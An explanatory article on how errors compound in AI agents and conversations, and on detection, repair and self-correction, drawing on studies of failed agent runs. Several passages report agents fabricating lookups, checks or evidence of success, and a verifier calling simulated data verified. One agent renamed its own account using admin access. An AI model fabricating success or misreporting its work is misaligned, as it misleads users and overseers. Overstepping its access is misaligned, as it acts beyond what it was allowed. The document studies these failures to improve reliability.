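# Error recovery in conversational and agentic AI systems

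## Errors, detection and recovery: the basic terms and arithmetic

Error recovery in an AI system means reaching the goal, or at least stopping safely, after something has gone wrong. The systems covered here run on language models, programs that take in text and produce text to follow it. A mistake in answering a single question affects only that answer, but in an hour-long conversation or a fifty-step task, everything that comes later can build on an early mistake. The outcome then depends on what catches the mistake as well as on how often mistakes occur.

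### How one output becomes the next input

By default, the model behind a chat assistant keeps nothing between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, its documentation for Claude developers, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation so far with each request, including the model's earlier replies. The developer may also write some of those replies. A false claim in one reply therefore becomes part of the input for later replies, and nothing in the text marks it as false.

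An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions such as tool calls and reading their results. A tool can be any program the model has access to, such as a flight search or a payment service. The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and schedules checks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the otherwise unchanged prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the prompt exceeds the model's input limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which can still contain an earlier mistake.

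A model's context is all the text it reads before its next output. It often includes a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers or acts. The user sees much less. In Kim, Nam and colleagues' (2026) formal description of customer-service agents, the user has the visible messages, while the agent's context also holds its reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. When a user asks for a flight, the context gains the search call, including the destination, and the list of flights it returned. A user who never sees the search call can hardly notice a mistake in it.

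### A misread date

A British customer writes to an airline's AI agent, "Please move my flight to 7/8," meaning 7 August. The agent reads the request (step 1), opens the booking (step 2) and notes the new travel date as 8 July (step 3). It searches for flights on 8 July, compares fares and picks a flight. At step 7 it messages the customer with the flight number, departure time and price, and she agrees. It cancels her old seat, charges her card for the difference and, at step 10, sends the confirmation. These ten steps and their results make up the run. The agent carried out the last seven steps competently but for the wrong day, and no tool returned an error message.

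Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), distinguish the fault (the cause), the error (the part of a system's state that may lead to failure) and the failure (the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service). They stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system and so cause no failure. For agents and conversations, an error is a wrong belief, plan, message or stored value along the way, and a failure is a final outcome that does not meet the task's requirements. The date noted at step 3 is an error, which led to a failure when the customer got a ticket for the wrong day. If the agent had reread her message at step 4 and changed the date, the error would not have caused a failure. *Aegis* (2025), which classifies 142 failed agent runs, similarly leaves out slips, such as a mistyped command,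 that the agent corrects without any effect on the outcome.

A cascading failure is one in which a single error causes further errors in later steps or in other agents. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) traces the idea to earlier systems research on local disruptions that spread through connected structures. In an agent, an error spreads when later steps rely on it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which covers groups of agents that work together, counts a false claim as adopted only when another agent commits to it or uses it as a premise, not when an agent merely repeats it. The wrong date spreads in the same way, because the search depends on the date, the choice of flight on the search, and the payment on the choice of flight.

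*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The paper also analyzes 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and places the typical origin of the error 18% of the way through, so a mistake at step 3 of 10 would be slightly later than typical. A language model annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues had no measure of how far human annotators would agree with it.

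Detection is the moment a model, tool, checker or person treats something as wrong. If nothing was wrong, the detection is a false alarm. An explicit tool fault is easy to detect because it returns an error message, whereas a silent one returns a well-formed but wrong result. The airline's tools had neither kind of fault, which makes the misread date harder to spot than most errors. Researchers often measure detection and recovery through fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a fault at a chosen step, so that they know what was wrong and when, and then observe how the system responds.

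Detecting an error does not guarantee recovery. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports tests of ten agents that work through a computer's command line. When a check correctly exposed a wrong solution, the agents repaired it in 49% of cases on average, with a range of 24% to 76% across models. Stopping safely also counts as recovery. If an airline agent becomes unsure of the date at step 8 and hands the case to a human, it avoids charging anyone for the wrong flight, even though it has not completed the change.

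Error recovery is different from error prevention. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault prevention, which keeps faults from occurring, from fault tolerance, which avoids failure when faults are present. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction for conversation. To prevent errors, a system tries to infer the user's intent and respond correctly; to recover, it has to diagnose what went wrong and get from there to the user's goal. Giving the customer a calendar to click on would be prevention, whereas recovery starts once "8 July" is in the agent's context.

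### The arithmetic

Suppose a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and any error is fatal. The chance of success is then

(1 − e)^n

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states this as a proposition, assuming that the steps fail independently and with the same probability, and that the answer is right only if every step is right. Under these assumptions, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time (e = 0.02) succeeds at a ten-step task like the flight change 82% of the time, a 50-step task 36% of the time, and a 200-step task about 2% of the time.

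Now add a check after every step, with four more probabilities:

- d, that the check detects an error
- r, that the system repairs a detected error
- f, that the check raises a false alarm on a correct step
- h, that the "repair" after a false alarm damages the correct step

A step can end up right in two ways. It was right at first (probability 1 − e) and survived the check (probability 1 − fh), or it was wrong at first and the system caught and fixed it (probability edr). Adding the two gives the per-step success rate:

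s = (1 − e)(1 − fh) + edr = 1 − e(1 − dr) − (1 − e)fh

and success over the whole task is s^n. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, uses the same model with different letters. The table applies it to 50 steps. Wherever there is a check, d = 0.6 and r = 0.8.

| Case | e | f | h | s | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.02 | – | – | 0.9800 | 36% |
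| Check without false alarms | 0.02 | 0 | – | 0.9896 | 59% |
| Check with false alarms | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.9847 | 46% |
| More accurate agent, no check | 0.005 | – | – | 0.9950 | 78% |
| More accurate agent, check with false alarms | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.9924 | 68% |

If the check raises no false alarms, it effectively multiplies the error rate by 1 − dr, here 0.52. That helps almost as much as halving e through prevention, which would give 61% success. Only the product of d and r matters, so excellent detection helps little when repair is poor. If r falls from 0.8 to the 0.49 that the command-line agents achieved, success drops from 59% to 49%.

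False alarms cancel more than half of the gain, even though only 10% of correct steps trigger one and only 5% of false alarms do harm. This is because correct steps far outnumber wrong ones. At these rates, about 89% of all alarms are false.

Checking helps only as long as the errors it fixes outnumber the correct steps it spoils:

edr > (1 − e)fh

Dividing both sides by (1 − e)dr gives e/(1 − e) > fh/(dr), so the odds of an error must exceed the check's ratio of harm to benefit. For the agent in the first three rows, with h still at 0.05, the break-even false-alarm rate is about 20%. With f at 0.10, the check does more harm than good once e falls below about 1%, which is why it makes the more accurate agent worse. A check that improved an older model's results can therefore worsen its successor's, even if the check hasn't changed.

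In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) derive the same trade-off for loops that repeatedly check and repair one answer. Let b be the probability that the current answer is right, α the probability that a repair turns a wrong answer right, and β the probability that a repair ruins a right one. Another round changes the expected correctness by (1 − b)α − bβ, so it is expected to do harm once b exceeds α/(α + β). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, that limit is about 91%. In some of their recorded repairs, β came close to 0.94. Their model also shows that a weak or drifting checker can hide the damage, because the share of answers it accepts can keep rising while the share that are right falls.

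Few real values for these quantities are available. Dastidar measured some in a commercial agent that edits spreadsheets, where a separate program recalculates the formulas and a small model compares the results with the task. This check flagged 8 of 40 wrong spreadsheets and none of 357 correct ones, and the system repaired 6 of the 8. So d was about 0.20 and r about 0.75, and most of the room for improvement was in detection. These rates are for whole tasks and come from a company's evaluation of its own product. If they applied to each step, they would raise the 50-step agent's success rate from 36% to only 42%.

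At the other extreme, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a perfect checker with unlimited fresh attempts at each step. No errors remain at the end, and the task takes the equivalent of n(1 + c)/(1 − e) model calls on average, where one check is equivalent to c calls. If c = 1, the 50-step task takes the equivalent of 102 calls. Almost all of the increase comes from checking steps that were already correct.

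To keep the calculation simple, the formula assumes that steps are independent and that the error rate is constant. But a model may make more errors once its context contains its own earlier errors, a tendency known as self-conditioning, and *seqBench* (2025) reports first errors in places that do not fit a fixed, independent rate. Wang and colleagues call the simple power law only a baseline, because dependence between steps can make the true success rate much higher or lower.

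The formula also assumes that the system can catch an error only immediately after it occurs, and that every unrepaired error is fatal. This seems too harsh. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which used language models as judges, 69.5% of runs with a mistake never recovered to solve the task, so about 30% did. Wang and colleagues sketch a model that allows for late recovery, in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails irreversibly with probability 0.05. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs have not irreversibly failed after 100 steps. If they recover with probability 0.25 per step, that rises to about 60%. The parameters are illustrative, but the flight example works the same way, since noticing the date at step 6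 is nearly as good as noticing it at step 4, but noticing it after step 9 is much worse.

### Four views and where they part

Researchers and engineers disagree about what should detect and repair an agent's errors. Some favor self-correction, in which the model finds and fixes its own errors without outside information, since it already has the whole context. Others want an external checker (a program, tool, second model or person outside the agent) to judge each step, because whatever led the model to write "8 July" may also lead it to approve that date. Another option is a rollback, in which the system returns to a checkpoint after an error and continues from there. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's context, its environment or both. If it is unclear what the user meant, it may be best to repair the conversation by asking the customer which day she wants.

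These views differ on four questions. The first is whether agents detect when something has gone wrong. The second is whether a failed attempt should stay in the agent's context as a warning, or whether it makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. The third is what restoring a saved state leaves unrepaired. For example, it does not reverse a charge on a customer's card, which requires a compensation, a new action such as a refund that offsets one that cannot be undone. The fourth is whether recovery methods reduce cascading failures over a whole run or mostly catch errors that would have done little harm.

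## How a mistake spreads through an agent's run

An early mistake can spoil later steps in two ways. Later steps may use the wrong value, as the flight search did with 8 July, and reach a wrong result even if they make no new errors. The mistake may also make the model less accurate from then on, leading to new errors that don't come from using the wrong value. Anyone who reads a run can trace a wrong value through it. To show the second effect, researchers have to control how many errors the model has already made.

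### A running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model is given one or more of these words, so it never has to decide what to do next. It looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth −15, the right reply is 25.

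A turn counts as correct if the model adds correctly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the model replies 35 instead of 25 and the next word is worth 10, a reply of 45 counts as correct. The score therefore counts only new errors.

Sinha and colleagues first tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each turn had one word, and the models answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so the error rate was not constant.

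The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To tell these apart, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones and varied the share of wrong totals among them. Accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 100 even when every earlier total was correct, and that drop must come from length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. Since the length stayed the same, the errors must have caused this further drop, which is self-conditioning. The suggested explanation is that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

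Larger models were better at handling long histories but not at handling errors in them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports a related effect in 22 models, where a model's earlier answers influence its answers to later, different questions. Removing a single direction from each model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) eliminated the effect, so it may have a fairly simple internal basis.

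Thinking before each answer did help. A thinking model has learned to write a reasoning trace first, through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate when the entire history was wrong as when it was right. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step was not enough. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why thinking helps. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for a correct result rather than a plausible continuation, or the model may approach each turn afresh because traces from earlier turns are no longer in the context. The traces did not refer back to earlier answers, so the models presumably added up the words again from the start. An agent can do something similar only if the original inputs are still in its context.

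The appendices describe tests of simpler fixes. One was a prompt that told the model to recheck its previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. Gemma3 models became more accurate in early turns, but their longer replies used up the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and often failed at the check, sometimes making arithmetic mistakes as they recalculated. Another fix was to keep only the most recent turns in the context. This worked well for Gemma3 12B, which lasted longer the fewer turns its context held. But the task requires only the latest total from earlier turns. In the flight example, trimming the context could remove the customer's message, the only text that shows the date is wrong.

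Trimming had the opposite effect in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026). Nine mostly older models worked through sequences of operations, such as updates to account balances, with either the full history or a shortened one that carried the current state forward. Each doubling of the task's length cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by half with the shortened one. The study has a single author and some inconsistencies (the text reports eight of the nine models at or near the maximum score on two-step tasks, but the table shows seven). Still, it is a reason not to treat trimming as a general remedy.

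Some late errors don't come from earlier ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model kept a running count without errors until the researchers inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step. The count then failed in every repetition, even though the inserted text contained no mistakes by the model.

It is much less certain how often self-conditioning matters in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating their earlier mistakes. They estimate that agents did this in roughly 20% of failures in GAIA (research questions that require tools), 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) and 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping). Nobody varied the history in these runs, so the repetition may have other causes. For example, an agent may repeat a failed call because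 it misunderstood the error message rather than because it copied its earlier text. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) draws this distinction for small models. Sinha and colleagues also warn that judging which steps in such tasks are correct is subjective.

### Ninety-five failed runs

To find out where errors enter, Wang and colleagues filled in an "episode record" with 38 fields for each of their failed runs. Each record covers one error, from its origin through the steps that reused it to the visible failure. It also includes whether anything in the run contradicted the error, who flagged it, what response followed and which controls could have caught it. If a run contains several errors, the record covers the earliest one whose consequences reach the failure.

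Their example is the agent that renamed its own chat account after Alex Turner, the colleague it was supposed to ask. The error originated when the agent, logged in as an administrator, decided to rename the account instead of searching the staff directory. It then sent its question to the wrong person and believed it had asked Alex. Two tool results showed what had happened, but the agent used neither, so the fields for detection and response are empty. The account kept its new name, and restoring the agent's context would not have changed the name back. This run comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated company, and is not one of the 95.

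Eighty-eight of the 95 come from *Who&When*, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions. Twenty-nine of these used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The other 59 used CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts for each question. The remaining seven of the 95 come from a mixed collection.

In *Who&When*, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was another 67% of the run. In 42% of all 95 runs, the error began as a bad decision made despite adequate information. In 26%, it began as a fabrication, where an agent stated a fact it had never obtained, claimed a lookup or check it had never performed, or gave a tool a made-up input. Another 11% began with a misread or dropped observation, a category that would include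 the misread date. These errors tended to take more steps to surface than fabrications, with a median of 8.5 against 5.

In 68 runs (72%), evidence in the run contradicted the error before the failure. In 60 of these (88%), the agents made no use of it. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

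An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none removed the wrong state completely and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the agent's next action but not the belief behind the problem, so the agent returned to the same loop.

Agents do sometimes repair their errors. The sample contains only failed runs, and a run with a successful repair would often have succeeded and so been excluded. Even so, some of the failed runs include repairs. In 11 of the 88 *Who&When* runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure later than the step that the collection's human annotators had marked as decisive. In most of these 11 runs, the agents had repaired the marked error, and a different one caused the failure.

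For each run, the record also lists the controls that would have detected the error and could have acted on the affected part of the system. The last column counts the runs in which a control was the most direct option.

| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 70 runs (74%) | 11 runs |
| Task contract that fixes goals and limits at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
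| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for ending a stalled run | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Runtime policy on the agent's actions | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Coordination rules between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Separation of information flows | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoint | 1 (1%) | 0 |

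An independent judge ranks first because the evidence was so often available to read. Recording sources was the most direct control in more cases than any other, mainly because a ban on storing claims without a source would have stopped many fabrications. Checkpoints rank last, presumably because a saved state does not show that anything is wrong. Wang and colleagues asked separately whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. It would have been in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the restored agent would have followed it again.

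These are judgments by Claude, the language model that annotated the runs, about what would have happened. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Without a measure of human agreement, the main outside check is that the step Claude marked as the mistake's origin was within one step of the one humans marked as decisive in 52 of 88 runs, although the two labels mean slightly different things. The tasks were sandboxed, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or third-party system, so the sample provides almost no evidence about errors that lead to payments or other lasting effects.

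A text search of the whole *Who&When* collection, done without relying on the annotation, found that the model provider's content filter had shut down the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of them, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The agents in these runs may have lost a chance to recover. *Who&When* attributes 21 of the 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator.

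### From the decisive error to the first symptom

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a larger sample and better labels. It covers 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed, on command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. The runs used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. A language model drafted the labels, but two people independently reviewed every failed run, with high agreement, and settled the final labels.

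Researchers marked three points in each failed run. The decisive error is the error that determines the failure, though it need not be the first in the run. Lock-in is the point after which they observed no successful recovery. The third point is when the error first becomes visible. The median failed run had 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16.

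In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong directory. At step 23, it tried to save its work to the repository, and a tool finally reported that there was no repository in that directory.

The medians for the decisive error and lock-in were five steps apart, but the median gap within a single run was just one step. In 39% of failed runs there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Another model that read the runs up to various points flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

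As in the multi-agent runs, the agents often had the information they needed. In 58% of failed runs, the decisive error came from ignoring, forgetting or misinterpreting it. The most common type, at 31%, was acting on an unverified assumption, as with the failed command at step 2.

Successful and failed runs contained visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and in only 37% of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on acting on a signal than on receiving one. Timing may explain part of the gap, though, because in failed runs they counted only responses before lock-in, and the first signal often came after it.

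After a run locked in, the agent stopped quickly in only 18% of cases. The most wasteful behavior was continuing to repair the wrong problem, which was the main activity in 24% of failed runs but took up 39% of all steps after lock-in. In 26% of failed runs, the agent also fabricated evidence of success, usually at or after lock-in. Fabrication was therefore mostly a result of failure in these runs, whereas it started the failure in a quarter of the multi-agent runs.

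### Do errors have to compound?

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time are bound to fail at long outputs. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely right only 37% of the time, and that chance soon falls close to zero as answers get longer. This is the formula (1 − e)^n with tokens in place of steps. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) develops a more formal version. It assumes that adding to two sequences never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. The paper therefore assumes that repair is impossible and does not prove it.

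Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that errors are neither uniform nor independent. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens are key tokens, which depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a correct output becomes roughly

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

For example, suppose an output has 1,000 tokens, of which 50 are key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest have an error rate of 0.01%. The chance of success is then about 55%, whereas a uniform 1% error rate would make it practically zero. But the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of key tokens, so the objection depends on key decisions becoming rarer as the output grows. Arbuzov and colleagues have indirect evidence for this but no fitted curves. They also point out that models correct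 themselves partway through a text, although their formula has no term for this. An agent's run may well add new key decisions at every stage.

Even if errors compound, they set no fixed limit on the length of task an agent can complete. Sinha and colleagues note that an agent with per-step accuracy p has an even chance of completing a task of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible.

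Researchers have also tried to settle the question with data from METR, a research organization that measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks take humans longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human time fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord read this as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He reversed this view in February 2026, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls as a task proceeds.

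*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a curve of success rate against task length cannot show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes, meaning that the agent's chance of success halves with every 10 minutes of task length, and the other half have a half-life of 100 minutes. The agent would succeed at 72% of 10-minute tasks and 25% of 100-minute tasks. If all tasks carried the same constant risk, a 72% success rate at 10 minutes would imply only about 4% at 100 minutes. The risk seems to fall with time, even though it is constant within every task, because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind.

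Zhao instead looks at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk is constant, two runs are as likely to both succeed as one run of a task twice as long. If the risk rises within a task, the second half of the longer task is riskier than a fresh start, so two runs correspond to a task less than twice as long. None of the main analyses of METR's data showed a falling risk. For the five leading models in an older release of the data, all the estimates that compare runs from separate batches pointed to a rising risk. In a newer release, this was true of only three of the five leading models that allowed the comparison. It was true of none of the ten models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people. Interpreting the pattern as rising risk also assumes that a long task is like a shorter one that continues. The same pattern would appear if long tasks were simply harder per minute.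 Zhao concludes that the question needs experiments that test the same task at several lengths.

Controlled experiments come closer to the exponential decline that LeCun's formula predicts, and some show a steeper one. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on repetitive tasks dropped sharply beyond a certain length because earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones. Mittal found that the exponential formula fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Such tasks offer few chances to correct mistakes, and without correction errors can compound even faster than the formula predicts.

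Agents sometimes repair their own errors when the task allows it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, compared failed runs of a GPT-4 model with those of a newer model and found the newer one much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning, and the models corrected the error as they continued in 27% of cases, without being prompted to check. In other cases, they reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

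The coding-agent runs provide the most direct test of the claim that errors must compound. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. All 1,184 failed runs contained a decisive error, so only about 177 of the 1,794 runs were free of errors. If every error were fatal, the success rate would have been 10% rather than 34%, which is enough to reject the claim. But only about 27% of the runs with an error succeeded, close to the 30% in *Locating Hidden Failures*. The errors in successful runs may also have been easier to fix. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

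## The case for letting the model correct itself

People who want the model to correct its own errors start from cases like the airline's agent writing down the wrong date, 8 July. No tool will flag the date, and a separate checker would need the customer's message to catch the mistake. The agent still has that message in its context and only has to reread it.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue for self-correction on reasoning problems in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They write that models often "possess the underlying 'knowledge' needed to arrive at the correct response" to questions they get wrong, but don't use it. A strong model can often fill in one part of a proof when given the rest, even if it could not write it all from scratch. A flawed first attempt should help in a similar way.

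Agents also have a practical need to correct themselves because the alternatives are limited. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews these alternatives for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. Nobody can reset a live website to an earlier state. Replaying the agent's earlier actions requires such a reset and becomes resource-intensive in long runs, and ready-made undo functions exist mainly in web browsers. Bang and colleagues therefore call the agent's ability to correct its own mistakes "an essential capability".

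### Two prompting methods from 2023

The first well-known attempts used prompts alone. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model draft, criticize and revise its own work:

1. A first prompt asks for a draft.
2. A second prompt shows the model its draft and asks for feedback. Worked examples in the prompt encourage the model to point to a particular fault and propose a particular change.
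3. A third prompt supplies the draft and the feedback and asks for a new version.

The second and third steps repeat up to four times, with all earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt. The model provides all the feedback. In one example, it wrote a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N, criticized the loop as slow, and replaced it with the formula N(N + 1)/2.

This worked well on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. With GPT-4, the score for writing a sentence that contains 20 to 30 required words rose from 15% to 45%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27% to 36%. On grade-school math problems, however, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to detect their errors. ChatGPT's feedback on the math answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the gain rose to more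 than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to agents that try the same task several times. An evaluator scores each attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the run and writes a short lesson, such as which action caused the later errors and what to do instead. The harness stores the lesson and resets the environment, and the agent starts again with the lesson in its context. The harness keeps at most three lessons.

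The evaluator differed from task to task:

| Task | Source of the verdict on an attempt |
|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld) | A rule that reacts to repeated actions or to more than 30 actions, or a language model's judgment |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) | Comparison with the correct answer |
| Programming | Tests that the model wrote itself |

With the hand-written rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 trials, while the same agent with plain restarts stopped improving after six or seven. On HotpotQA, a model given the relevant text still got 39% of questions wrong, and Reflexion raised its accuracy by 14 points. Having the model write a lesson raised accuracy by 8 points more than only showing it its previous attempt.

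A model can often explain a failure once it has been told that it failed. In Reflexion's HotpotQA experiments, that feedback came from the answer key, which a deployed agent doesn't have. Reflexion also depends on resetting the environment, and an airline agent that has charged a card cannot start over. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model's ability to evaluate itself, but add that "as LLM capabilities improve, we only expect this paradigm to get better over time".

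### The objection: who knows that the answer is wrong?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how well models correct their answers without being told whether those answers were right. They call this intrinsic self-correction, and they agree that it matters because good outside feedback is often unavailable in practice.

The experiment used three prompts, which asked the model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again in light of the review. In one version, as in some earlier work, the loop ended once the model's answer matched the correct one. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

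| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | Without it, round 1 | Without it, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
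| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

The answer key prevents the model from changing a right answer, so the score cannot fall. It also shows when the current answer is wrong, which helps in a multiple-choice test by ruling out an option. The common-sense questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had simply guessed among the options not yet ruled out, two rounds would have raised its score from 75.8% to about 88%, which is nearly all of the apparent gain from self-correction.

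Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 75% of the math problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one. The wrong options on the common-sense questions often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to review its answer pushed it toward one of them.

Huang and colleagues also found a weakness in Self-Refine's result on writing sentences that include required words. The feedback prompt had described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and the self-correction procedure lowered the score to 75.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of self-correction had come from the fuller instructions in the feedback prompt.

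The word "cannot" in the title is too strong for the better models in the study. Llama 2 fell from 62% to 36.5% on math after two rounds of review, but GPT-4 Turbo fell only from 91.5% to 91%, a difference of one question out of 200, when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain why. Results for the stronger models also varied with the wording of the review prompt. Still, none of the 2023 models tested gained anything from reviewing its own reasoning.

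### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Self-correction can fail because the model does not find the mistake or because it cannot fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and fixing separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple puzzles, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first wrong step in each. The mistakes were clear enough that human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the four kinds of puzzle they labeled.

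Models did much worse. GPT-4 picked the right step, or correctly found no mistake, in at most 53% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in only 15%. Judging each step separately helped the models locate mistakes but also produced more false alarms on flawless solutions.

To test fixing, Tyen and colleagues cut each PaLM 2 solution off just before its first wrong step, then had PaLM 2 write a different step and finish the solution from there. Depending on the puzzle, this turned 18% to 44% of the wrong answers into right ones. Cutting at a random step fixed only 5% to 22%, so knowing where the mistake was helped. Some right answers were lost, up to 11% on one kind of puzzle, because a solution can reach the right answer despite a mistake. On the shuffled-objects puzzle, they calculate that the procedure would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%.

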